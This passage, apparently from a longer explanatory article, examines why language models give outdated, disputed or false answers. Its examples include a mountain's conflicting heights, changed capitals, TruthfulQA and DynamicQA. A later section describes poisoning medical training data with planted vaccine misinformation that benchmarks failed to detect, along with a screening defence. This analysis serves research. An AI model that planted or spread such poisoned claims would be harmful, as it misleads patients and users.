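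In the other account, the model sometimes copies the height in the prompt, as long as it is believable. Copying in about 68% of cases would explain the result for 1,622 m, and the model would then also repeat 1,628 m about 68% of the time when the prompt contains it. It would make the same error about a mountain whose height had never been in dispute. A result between the two accounts' predictions would suggest that copying and stored support both contribute.

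Choosing the control number takes some care. Hiking the World mentions a third height of 1,595 m for Mount Bartle Frere, from the topographic map. The survey record also gives about 1,674 m, which is the summit's height above the ellipsoid (a smooth mathematical model of the Earth) rather than above sea level. A control of 1,617 m would also be unsuitable, because that is the height of Mount Ossa, Tasmania's highest mountain, and a model might associate it with lists of Australian peaks.

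A sentence that mentions a bank account but no number would show whether the change of subject alone shifts the probabilities. Putting a false height before a question about an equally obscure mountain with only one published height would show whether the error depends on the model having learned conflicting heights.

The missing control doesn't affect the plain-prompt measurements, which show that both heights had substantial support in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and some support in GPT-4o. It is still unclear why the bank balance had such a large effect. The prompt made no claim about the mountain, so this wasn't a context conflict in the usual sense, but the number in the answer may still have come from the prompt.

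### Errors without the number in the prompt

Better evidence for the stored conflict comes from prompts that don't contain 1,622. When the prompt included the bank balance, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro still gave 1,611 m, with the explanation that a more recent survey had replaced the older figure of 1,622 m. But when the blogger asked it in another conversation for a table of Australia's states and territories with their areas and maximum elevations, it listed Mount Bartle Frere at 1,622 m, a number that wasn't in the prompt.

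According to the blogger, the table prompt had the same effect on a range of models. The post offers three possible reasons:

- The models may have learned the outdated figure as a fact about Queensland, separately from what they had learned about the mountain.
- A table forces a model to fill in a number without discussing it.
- The numbers in the other rows may have had some influence.

Asking for Queensland's maximum elevation in an ordinary sentence would help separate the first reason from the other two, but the post doesn't report such a test.

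OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, mentioned both figures in the conversation the blogger recorded. It still preferred 1,622 m, which it described as the height officially recognised by the Queensland Government. The government's survey record contradicts this, but someone who read only the state's tourism page could have believed it. The Gemini and o1 results each come from a single conversation, so they show that these errors can happen but not how often they do.

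Newer models make the same error. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, at temperature 0 and with minimal reasoning. The collection accidentally includes two articles on this mountain. GPT-5-mini wrote one of them after following a link from its article on the Anglo-Zulu War, where "Bartle Frere" almost certainly meant the colonial governor. That article, *Bartle Frere*, gives the mountain's height as 1,611 m.

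The other, LLMpedia's *Mount Bartle Frere*, began from a link in an article on the Wet Tropics of Queensland and gives 1,622 m. LLMpedia's *Mountains of Queensland* and *Bellenden Ker Range* also give that height. All three appear to be by GPT-5-mini as well. At temperature 0, random sampling is unlikely to explain the difference, which leaves the title and the rest of the prompt as possible causes. But there is only one article per title, and nobody designed the comparison as a test.

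Other models also produce the old figure. It appears in LLMpedia's *Eastern Highlands*, written by Llama 3.3-70B, and in GPTKB's *Mount Bartle Frere*, extracted from one of OpenAI's GPT models.

The other details in the two articles about the mountain show what errors from missing knowledge look like. The articles' coordinates are about 16 km and 21 km from the surveyed summit. One article credits the first European ascent to a Malcolm Fraser in the 1880s, the other gives only the year 1886, and GPTKB names an expedition of 1873. Google's panel lists Christie Palmerston, on 26 October 1886. The models' details about the ascent vary from text to text, but the heights they give are always one of the two published figures.

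Both articles also get the mountain's prominence wrong. Prominence is how far a summit rises above the lowest ground on the best route to a higher one. It equals height only for the highest peak on a landmass, and Mount Kosciuszko is higher than this mountain. Google's panel lists the prominence as 4,354 feet, or about 1,327 m, but one article gives 1,611 m for both height and prominence, and the other gives 1,622 m for both. The model most likely repeated the number it had just written on the line above. If so, a nearby number can end up in an answer where it doesn't belong, a possibility the bank-balance experiment left open.

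Automatic fact-checking may not catch an outdated height. Saeed and Razniewski had another model compare up to ten claims from each article with Wikipedia or a selection of reputable websites. For GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker classed 68.4% of claims as supported and 1.2% as contradicted, and had too little evidence to classify the rest. If the page it uses for Mount Bartle Frere still gives the old height, the checker will count 1,622 m as supported and 1,611 m as false.

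## Capitals and other facts that change or are disputed

Documents can contradict each other even when nobody has made a mistake. In 1997 Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to Akmola, which was renamed Astana in 1998, Nur-Sultan in 2019 and Astana again in 2022. A page from 1995 that names Almaty, one from 2010 that names Astana and one from 2021 that names Nur-Sultan were all correct when written. Other questions have several answers at once. Spain governs Ceuta, a city on the North African coast, but Morocco claims it. A Spanish and a Moroccan textbook can therefore place it in different countries, and each will be right from its own government's point of view. Knowing the dates is enough to reconcile the pages about Kazakhstan, but not the two textbooks.

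Pretraining has no rule for preferring newer pages to older ones. Suppose that people had published pages about Kazakhstan's capital at a constant rate since 1998, and that all these pages were still online. In September 2022, just before the city was renamed Astana again, there would have been almost 21 years of pages naming Astana and three and a half years of pages naming Nur-Sultan. Only 14% of the pages would have named Nur-Sultan, so a model whose output probabilities matched these frequencies would have given the outdated name, Astana, under greedy decoding. The growth of the web increases the share of newer names, but the number of new pages per year would have had to double about every three and a half years for Nur-Sultan to reach half.

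The same model would be right today without having learned about the latest name change, so "Astana" is weak evidence that a model is up to date. A better test would be to ask what the capital was called in 2021. A model could also answer "Almaty" for reasons unrelated to old pages, because Almaty is still Kazakhstan's largest city and is strongly associated with the country, as Sydney is with Australia.

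### Old pages in new training data

Developers often publish a training cutoff, the date at which they stopped collecting text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested whether a model's knowledge really matches that date. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

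Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means a better prediction. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. They call the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's effective cutoff.

| Model | Wikipedia copy in the training data | Newest web crawl | Best-fitting Wikipedia version |
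|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020, included three times | 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | January 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None | February 2023 | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's developers included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model fits Wikipedia as it was almost four years earlier. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data for versions of the same pages, and more than 80% of those they found dated from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for large training sets. A new release of Common Crawl contains whatever its crawler found online at the time, including old copies of Wikipedia pages that other websites never updated. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still learned from such copies.

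Developers try to remove duplicates, but near-duplicates often remain. One pair of documents in C4, a widely used training set, differed only in blank spaces. Removing duplicates can also make a model more out of date. The developers of Pythia trained a second version on data without duplicates, which removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. The effective cutoff then moved earlier, because older copies from the web made up a larger share of the copies that remained.

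The method measures how well a model fits whole pages, and most of a page stays the same when one fact changes. A model could fit the 2019 version of the article on Kazakhstan best and still give the capital's 2022 name. The study therefore shows that the training data contains a lot of outdated text, but researchers would have to ask models questions to show that this text leads to outdated answers.

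### Naming the wrong office-holder

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) put 3,511 such questions, about particular years between 2010 and 2026, to six models with 2 to 9 billion weights. To write the questions, they used Wikidata to list, with exact dates, the successive heads of government, football coaches, chairs and company owners for 1,342 posts or companies. The table covers only questions whose correct answer was already in place at the model's cutoff.

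| Model | Cutoff | Correct name | Another holder, already replaced by the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | September 2022 | 279 | 130 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 422 | 279 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | December 2023 | 538 | 335 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | June 2024 | 261 | 252 |
| Gemma-2 9B | June 2024 | 763 | 545 |
| Gemma-2 2B | June 2024 | 352 | 362 |

Llama-2 answered that Toshiba owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp. The models gave only one to two correct answers for every answer that named a holder from the wrong time, so a late enough cutoff doesn't guarantee the right name. But some of these errors may name a later holder instead of an earlier one, since a model asked about 2012 could name someone who took over in 2015. The models also often lacked the fact. The researchers class another 1,611 to 2,682 answers per model as confabulated, and many of the questions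 concern obscure posts, such as the coach of the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva.

Elbadry and colleagues mainly aimed to detect facts that had changed after a model's cutoff. They trained a linear classifier on each model's internal state at the start of its answer, much as Joshi and colleagues did with their invented equations. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers reached 0.83 to 0.95 on facts they hadn't seen in training. Existing methods, which mostly look for signs of uncertainty or error, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, averaged 0.54, because a model that has learned only the old answer tends to repeat it.

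A model can't have learned in 2022 that a club would replace its coach in 2024, so the classifier must be detecting something that goes along with change, such as the type of position or the time since the cutoff. The researchers removed one such clue by training and testing only on questions about years after the cutoff. Before this correction, the classifiers had relied partly on the year in the question, and their scores were 0.07 higher on average.

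To rule out other clues in the question, the researchers gave identical prompts to two models, one with a cutoff before the change and one with a cutoff after it. Across twelve pairings, the classifier score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff 97.5% to 99.8% of the time. They conclude that the classifier detects the model's knowledge. This is less certain than it appears from the percentages, because each model has its own classifier, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff. The two classifiers could also score the same prompt differently if each had learned roughly which years fall after its model's cutoff.

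A further experiment suggests a link between outdated answers and internal conflict. The researchers computed the average difference between the internal states behind outdated answers and those behind correct ones, then added this difference to the models' states as they answered. In all five models tested, the outdated name lost support, and the current holder's name gained support or stayed about level. The same intervention shifted support between rival names even when the original answer was correct, so the researchers think the difference is a signal of competition between possible holders rather than of an answer's age. Removing this signal changed none of Llama-2's 300 answers and fewer than 10% of the answers in three other models, so the models seem to make little use of it. The study doesn't cover disputed facts, and it is unknown whether larger models contain the same signal.

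### DynamicQA

The most direct study of how conflicting facts respond to new information is *DYNAMICQA*, which has three sets of questions:

- 2,500 static questions, about facts that nobody had edited on Wikidata.
- 2,495 temporal questions, about facts with more than one edit and up to 23.
- 694 disputable questions, drawn from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects. The researchers looked for edits in which one user replaced a word and another user changed it back, and used the two words as rival answers.

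The researchers use the number of Wikidata edits to estimate how often a fact changes, but people also make edits to correct mistakes. To build the disputable set, the researchers filtered out vandalism and synonyms and then had people check every question, but the checkers agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Each question comes with two versions of a passage from Wikipedia. For static and temporal facts, one version contains the recorded answer and the other a similar but false substitute. For disputable facts, each version contains one of the two rival answers. The researchers put each question to three models, each with about 7 billion weights, with and without a passage. They call a model persuaded if it switches to the passage's answer, and stubborn if it repeats its own answer even though the passage contradicts it.

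| Model | Persuaded: static | Temporal | Disputable | Stubborn: static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 6.2% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

All three models adopted the passage's answer less often for temporal facts than for static ones, by 17 to 19 percentage points. The researchers conclude that internal conflict makes facts harder to update. But the models kept their original answers only 0.6 to 3.2 points more often, which explains little of the difference. In most of the other cases, the model must have switched to a third answer, neither its own nor the passage's. (Some original answers may have already matched the passage's, but probably few, since without a passage the models answered only 7% to 10% of temporal questions correctly.)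 The passages may be part of the reason. The sample passage for the question of who produced *Titanic* names James Cameron and twelve actors, so a model could easily choose the wrong name.

The low scores without a passage also make it unclear how much conflict there was to measure, because a model that gets nine out of ten questions wrong could equally have stored two answers or none.

*DYNAMICQA* measures internal conflict in two ways, both based on ten sampled answers grouped by meaning. The first is semantic entropy, which should be higher for temporal facts than for static ones if temporal facts produce more conflict. Without a passage, it was higher for temporal facts in Mistral (11.7 against 11.5) and Qwen2 (11.1 against 10.4), but lower in Llama-2 (17.4 against 17.7).

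The second, the coherent persuasion score, measures how far a passage $c$ shifts a model's answers:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} D(P_i \,\|\, Q_j).$$

Here the answers fall into $m$ groups without the passage and $n$ groups with it, and $P_i$ and $Q_j$ are the model's average probability distributions for the answers in each group. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A high score means the passage changed the answers a lot. For Llama-2, the average was 6.87 for static facts, 6.59 for temporal ones and 5.60 for disputable ones, and the order was the same for the other two models.

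### What the correlations measure

For Llama-2 on temporal facts, *DYNAMICQA* reports that the persuasion score has a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits, 0.101 with the subject's popularity (measured by Wikipedia page views) and 0.003 with semantic entropy. Passages therefore shift answers somewhat less when people have edited the fact more often, while the entropy of the answers beforehand does not predict how far a passage will shift them.

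*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites these figures as correlations with resistance to the prompt, which reverses their meaning. A correlation of −0.27 with resistance would mean that facts with more edits were easier to override. The paper also gives the popularity figure as −0.10, although the original has no minus sign. The original could contain a misprint, since its regression, which estimates the effects of several factors together, gives popularity a negative coefficient.

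Even with the right sign, the effect of edits is small. A correlation of −0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variation in the persuasion score, and the whole regression explains 14% for Llama-2. The number of edits is the strongest predictor for Llama-2, but the popularity of the answer has a slightly larger coefficient for Mistral, and semantic entropy with the passage present has the largest coefficient for Qwen2.

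### When models follow a document

Jeripity Venkata also ran his own tests on much newer models. He took 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions such as who directed a film, and for each one wrote a plain sentence giving a false answer. In one condition, he gave the model this sentence and then the question. In another, the model first answered from memory, and in the next turn he presented the sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. For 100 of the questions, he also tested explicit instructions to use only the document or to rely on the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

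| Model | Document alone | After its own answer: obscure subjects | After its own answer: well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

All five models gave the false answer every time when told to use only the document. The instruction made more difference than anything else in the study for every model except DeepSeek V3, which followed the document less often after giving its own answer than when told to rely on its own knowledge. But DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer in about a quarter of the cases where it had already answered, so its low figures there are only partly due to repeating its original answer.

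The layout of the conversation also affected how often GPT-5.5 followed the document, even when the question, document and stored knowledge were the same. When a single message restated the model's earlier answer and then contradicted it, the model followed the document 98% of the time. When the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn, this fell to 84%.

Jeripity Venkata found that popularity predicted resistance, but the number of Wikidata edits didn't. He suggests this is because PopQA mostly contains stable facts. However, *DYNAMICQA* also took its static and temporal questions from PopQA, so the way the two studies counted edits may matter more. *DYNAMICQA* counted edits to the fact in question, while Jeripity Venkata counted edits to the subject's whole entry, as he acknowledges. For example, a change to a politician's entry usually doesn't concern who the politician's father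 is.

### A passage and a stray number

An irrelevant bank balance could change GPT-4o's answer about Mount Bartle Frere even if conflicting facts resist correction, because the two tests presented models with different kinds of answers. The balance contained 1,622, a height the model had already learned. DynamicQA's altered passages for temporal facts contained a substitute similar to the recorded answer, rather than a former answer the model was likely to have stored.

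The balance was only just strong enough to change GPT-4o's answer. The same balance would not be enough to make the model give an answer that had almost no stored support to begin with. Even when a model switches easily between two stored answers about a fact, it can therefore be hard to get it to give a new one.

That still doesn't explain why temporal facts were harder to change than static ones. Suppose a model gives one stored answer a probability of 98% and the passage's answer 2%. The passage must then multiply the odds of its answer against the stored one by 49 to make the two equally likely. If two stored answers have 49% each and the passage's answer still has 2%, the factor is only 24.5. On this simple account, conflict should make a new answer slightly easier to introduce, but *DYNAMICQA* found the opposite. The cause may lie in the passages or the questions. Models may also have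 learned to rely less on passages about changeable facts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The disputable questions are closer to the mountain case, because both answers appeared on Wikipedia and a model could have learned either. All three models adopted the passage's answer more often for these questions than for temporal facts, which fits the idea that a model accepts an answer more readily if it has already learned some support for it. But the two sets contain different kinds of question, so the difference could have another cause. A proper test would use one fact and two passages, such as one naming Nur-Sultan as Kazakhstan's capital and one naming a Kazakh city that has never been the capital.

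The experiments also differ in size and in what counts as success. The bank balance result comes from one fact and one large model, and the change made a correct answer false. DynamicQA averages over thousands of facts in small models, which usually started with a wrong answer. The results don't contradict each other, and neither shows that conflicting facts are easy or hard to change in general.

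### The language of the question

The language of a question about a disputed fact can point the model towards one group of documents, as a formal or casual style does in the account of Joshi and colleagues. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, tested this with 251 disputed territories. They asked which country each territory belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages. Machine translation could favour one side, so they translated the sentence pattern and the place names separately.

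In an example from Li and colleagues, a model places Ceuta in Spain when asked in Spanish or English, and in Morocco when asked in Arabic. Across their dataset, the answers of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, agreed between languages 63% of the time, compared with 43.5% for random choices. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to the prevailing views in each language's training text, but they didn't count how often those views appear in it.

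A model asked about disputed territory doesn't always favor the country whose language the question is in. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4o about the Spratly Islands, which six countries dispute. It answered China in Chinese, but Vietnam in Vietnamese, English, Malay and Tagalog, even though Malaysia and the Philippines also have claims. When the researchers added English documents to the Chinese questions, the answer changed to Vietnam. Most of the documents were neutral, so their language may have mattered more than their content. Asking for citations also changed the English and Malay answers from Vietnam to China.

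A model can also give different answers in different languages even when no documents disagree. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models in 13 languages, with about 800 questions per language on which country a person, place or event belongs to. Several models correctly answered in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai comes from Saudi Arabia, but not in English or Swahili. This can happen even if no English page gives him another nationality, because the models had learned the fact from text in one language and failed to use it in another. Oji and colleagues similarly found that facts carried over only partly from English to Persian.

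Llama-3-70B, the best of the 14 models, made errors on 2.4% of questions in the language of the country concerned and on 9.9% in other languages. Gemma-2-2B's error rates were 10% and 46%. Some errors came from misreading a name. Llama-3-70B, when asked in Hindi where Dijon is, confused it with Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil.

Guessing could explain part of the gap. In the test by Aggarwal and colleagues, the right answer to an Arabic question in the home-language group is always Saudi Arabia. A model that had learned none of the facts, but always named the country it most associates with the question's language, would get every question in that group right and almost all the others wrong.

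A model asked in Arabic whether Ceuta belongs to Spain or Morocco may answer Morocco because Arabic documents say so, or because it associates Arabic with Morocco more than with Spain. A control question in Arabic could ask the same about Málaga, a Spanish city that Morocco doesn't claim. If the model answered Morocco again, its answer about Ceuta would be poor evidence that documents conflict.

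## Popular misconceptions and planted medical errors

When many people share a misconception, the documents that repeat it give the same wrong answer. Pages that blame arthritis on knuckle-cracking all make the same mistake, and people who get Australia's capital wrong tend to name Sydney. Under greedy decoding, this agreement can lead a model to return the wrong answer. Suppose that 40 of 100 documents give the right answer and the other 60 each give a different wrong one. A model that matches these frequencies will return the right answer, because each wrong answer has a probability of only 1%. If the 60 documents all give the same wrong answer, the model will return that answer instead.

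### Questions that invite a popular error

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models repeat popular misconceptions in *TruthfulQA*. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and tried them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They discarded the questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories.

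The team wanted to provoke imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that are probable given the training text. GPT-3 also made another kind of error, such as giving 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643), because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough. A model that fits its training text better should make fewer errors like that one, but it may repeat popular misconceptions more often.

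An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. A human participant with internet access answered 94% of the questions truthfully, compared with 58% for the best model. The human's answers were both truthful and informative for 87% of the questions, compared with 21% for the model.

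Larger models did worse. The table shows GPT-3 with the default prompt, a short list of trivia questions and answers, under greedy decoding.

| GPT-3 weights | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

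Much of the smallest model's score came from answers that gave the user no information. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The larger models mostly gave false answers in place of uninformative ones, and answers that were both truthful and informative did not become rarer with size.

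The researchers also put the largest model at a disadvantage by keeping questions it got wrong. On the 380 questions they hadn't tested on it, its average truth score (from 0 to 1) was 0.284, slightly above the 6.7-billion-parameter version's 0.258. The smallest model still did best, with 0.378. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models not used to select questions, also became less truthful with size, from 43.6% truthful answers for its smallest model to 26.8% for its largest.

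Two further tests suggest that the wording of the questions wasn't the cause. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. For instance, GPT-3 wrongly placed the origin of fortune cookies in China but correctly placed the origin of chocolate chip cookies in the United States. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning made little difference to the scores, and GPT-3 still gave a goldfish's memory span as three seconds.

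The second result shows that these errors differ from the conflicts Xu and colleagues describe, which they define by a model's inconsistent answers. A user who rewords the question to check the answer will often get the same misconception.

None of this involved counting documents, so the link to the training text is an inference. It is plausible even if most writers don't believe the misconception. People rarely describe what happens after someone meets a black cat unless they are writing about the superstition, so the false answer could appear in most of the text that resembles the question.

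### What prompts and post-training changed

Lin and colleagues also gave the largest GPT-3 different prompts. The "helpful" prompt described a professor who had been told to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt contained sample answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist.

| Prompt | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
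|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Start of a blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The helpful prompt raised truthfulness by 37.7 percentage points, but 34.5 of those points came from uninformative answers, so it mainly made GPT-3 decline to answer more often. The harmful prompt is better evidence that context affects which stored answer the model gives, because it cut the share of truthful and informative answers by 7.3 points while the model still answered almost every question.

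Post-training had a larger effect than size. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human preferences, did better than the original, and so did WebGPT, which could search the web. Among the largest versions of several newer models, truthfulness began to rise with size again. The clearest comparison is between versions of Anthropic's early model with and without one training step. Anthropic trained the model to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without that step, its truthfulness fell with size, as in the older models. WebGPT did best of the group but still fell well short of the human participant.

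These scores describe models from 2021 and early 2022 and shouldn't be read as error rates for current chatbots. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret anyway, because the questions and reference answers have been public for five years and may be in its training data. The benchmark has other faults too:

- The researchers estimate that readers would dispute 2% to 6% of the verdicts. They reworded 43 questions after outside checks.
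- Joshi and colleagues point out that many questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often correct, so a model can gain points just by disagreeing.
- The automatic judge, a GPT-3 model trained on human verdicts, tends to misjudge long or carefully qualified answers, which are common in the output of modern chatbots.

A newer test, *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025), has a similar problem because most of its correct answers are "no". It pairs 81 yes-or-no questions about treatments, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, with conflicting documents to make 920 test items. GPT-4o answered 77.5% of the items correctly without seeing any document, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored 73.5%. GPT-4o wasn't simply answering "no" every time, because it scored 76.1% on a measure that weights the two answers equally, on which that program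 would score about 42%.

### Reliable and unreliable groups of authors

If a model has learned both the misconception and the truth, a little extra training might change which one it states. Joshi and colleagues, who use "persona" for the features shared by a group of reliable or unreliable authors, tested this with Alpaca. They trained it on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the remaining 164. None of the training questions contained facts that would help with the test. The last column of the table covers 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions. All figures are percentages of truthful answers.

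| Extra training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| Web search questions | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training Alpaca on true answers about some misconceptions made it more truthful about others, while the same amount of training on ordinary questions did not. Using a quarter as many true answers worked about as well. The researchers conclude that the training switched the model to a truthful persona instead of teaching it new facts.

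Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may arise simply because training on its true answers teaches a model to say "no" more often. Training on true answers raised the score on the other collection by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points on each score. The 24-point fall after training on false answers is too large to be due to chance. So the evidence that unreliability spreads across topics is stronger than the evidence that reliability does.

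The team found that Alpaca's internal state after the question partly predicts whether its answer will be truthful. This finding also has two interpretations. The state could represent a kind of author or, as the researchers mention, a false assumption in the question.

In their arithmetic experiments, the researchers could directly change the agents that produced the equations. Some agents were consistently reliable and others consistently unreliable. For comparison, the researchers created agents that were each reliable with some operators and unreliable with the rest, and that had little in common with one another. They also omitted one operator from the equations of four agents, then asked the trained network how those agents would use it.

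After training on the consistent agents, the network mostly gave true results for the agent that had been reliable elsewhere and false results for the one that had been unreliable. After training on the mixed agents, it showed no clear pattern and tended to give false results even for the most reliable of the four. Both training sets contained true results for every operator, but the network could extend an agent's reliability to a new operator only when reliable agents resembled one another.

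This shows that a small network can use such groups if they exist, but not that web authors form them. A doctor who is right about vaccines may be wrong about geography. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that real models could be relying on superficial features that accompany truthful text. If so, a false document with those features could influence a model more than it should.

### A small amount of planted text

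People can also deliberately publish false documents that agree with each other in places where developers collect training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this in a 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*. They inserted false medical information into a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could make a model harmful, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025).

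Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers' main figures. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. The quoted sentence doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If 10% of a model's outputs were harmful beforehand, a relative increase would bring the share to 10.5%, and a percentage-point increase would bring it to 14.8%. The clinical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the prompts as adversarial, so the increase isn't an error rate for patients' everyday questions.

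The most popular open benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works. Much of this could be because few of the benchmarks' questions cover the poisoned topics. If planted text changed 5% of a model's answers about vaccines, and 1% of a benchmark's questions were about vaccines, the score would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points.

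Medical exam questions may also measure the wrong ability. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and a version with extra medical training differed by less than 3 points on one such exam. When the prompt included a misleading document, the medical version was right 60.8% of the time and the general one 37.8%. This test created a context conflict, whereas Alber and colleagues changed the training data. In both studies, ordinary exam scores did not show differences in how models handle misinformation.

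### The ratio of false to true statements

A share of 0.001% sounds too small to matter, but it may be the wrong share to look at. Let $F$ be the amount of text that gives a false answer to a question, $T$ the amount that gives the true answer, and $N$ the size of the whole corpus. The two shares are

$$\text{false share of the corpus} = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad \text{false share on the question} = \frac{F}{F+T}.$$

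Frequency matching depends only on the second. Text about football or cookery increases $N$ but doesn't support either answer. With one million false tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, the first share is always 0.001%. The second is 1% if the corpus contains 99 million tokens of accurate text on the same question, 10% if it contains 9 million, and 50% if it contains one million. (This treats every token as equally influential, which is a simplification.)

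False claims are therefore most likely to mislead a model on obscure questions. Many accurate pages discuss whether vaccines are safe, but there may be almost none that contradict a false claim about a rare side effect.

The reported vaccine result doesn't test this explanation, because it gives false text only as a share of the whole corpus. A test would train several models on the same million false tokens, adding different amounts of accurate vaccine text for some and unrelated text for others. If the harm depends on the ratio of false to accurate vaccine text, adding accurate text should reduce it and adding unrelated text should make little difference. If the harm depends on the false share of the whole corpus, both should reduce it equally.

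### Screening for false claims

The defence that Alber and colleagues developed checks a model's output rather than its training data. It compares medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. NYU Langone reports that, in a simulation, the defence caught 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models.

The method also raised false alarms. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a precision of 81.3%, meaning that 81.3% of flagged outputs really were harmful. The review also reports an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and the detection rate $R$ as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, of 85.7%. With $R$ at 91.9%, that score implies a precision of 80.3%, so one of the published figures is slightly off. With either precision, nearly one in five warnings was wrong.

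Precision would be lower wherever harmful outputs are rarer than in the simulation. If half of the simulated outputs were harmful, for example, a precision of 80.3% means the method flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At those rates, only about 4% of warnings would be correct in a service where 1% of outputs were harmful.

Rarity is an even greater problem when screening the training text itself. A filter that finds 92% of the million planted tokens and wrongly flags just 1% of everything else would remove about a billion tokens of legitimate text along with 920,000 false ones. It might also delete articles that quote a myth to correct it, which would reduce $T$ and could leave the remaining false text with a larger share of the topic. *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* notes that there is far too much training text for people to check by hand.

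*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, another clinical review, recommends that developers and hospitals test models with deliberate misinformation, compare outputs with biomedical databases and keep monitoring for errors. It also recommends against treating benchmark scores as the main sign of safety.

### False climate claims after pretraining

*Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers taught false claims to a model that had already learned about the climate. They further trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA 2 on questions paired with false answers, as a stand-in for poisoned pretraining, which would have required training a model from scratch. They then tried several ways to repair the model and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare its answers with true and false reference claims.

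| Version of LLaMA 2 | Agrees with true claims | Contradicts true claims | Agrees with false claims |
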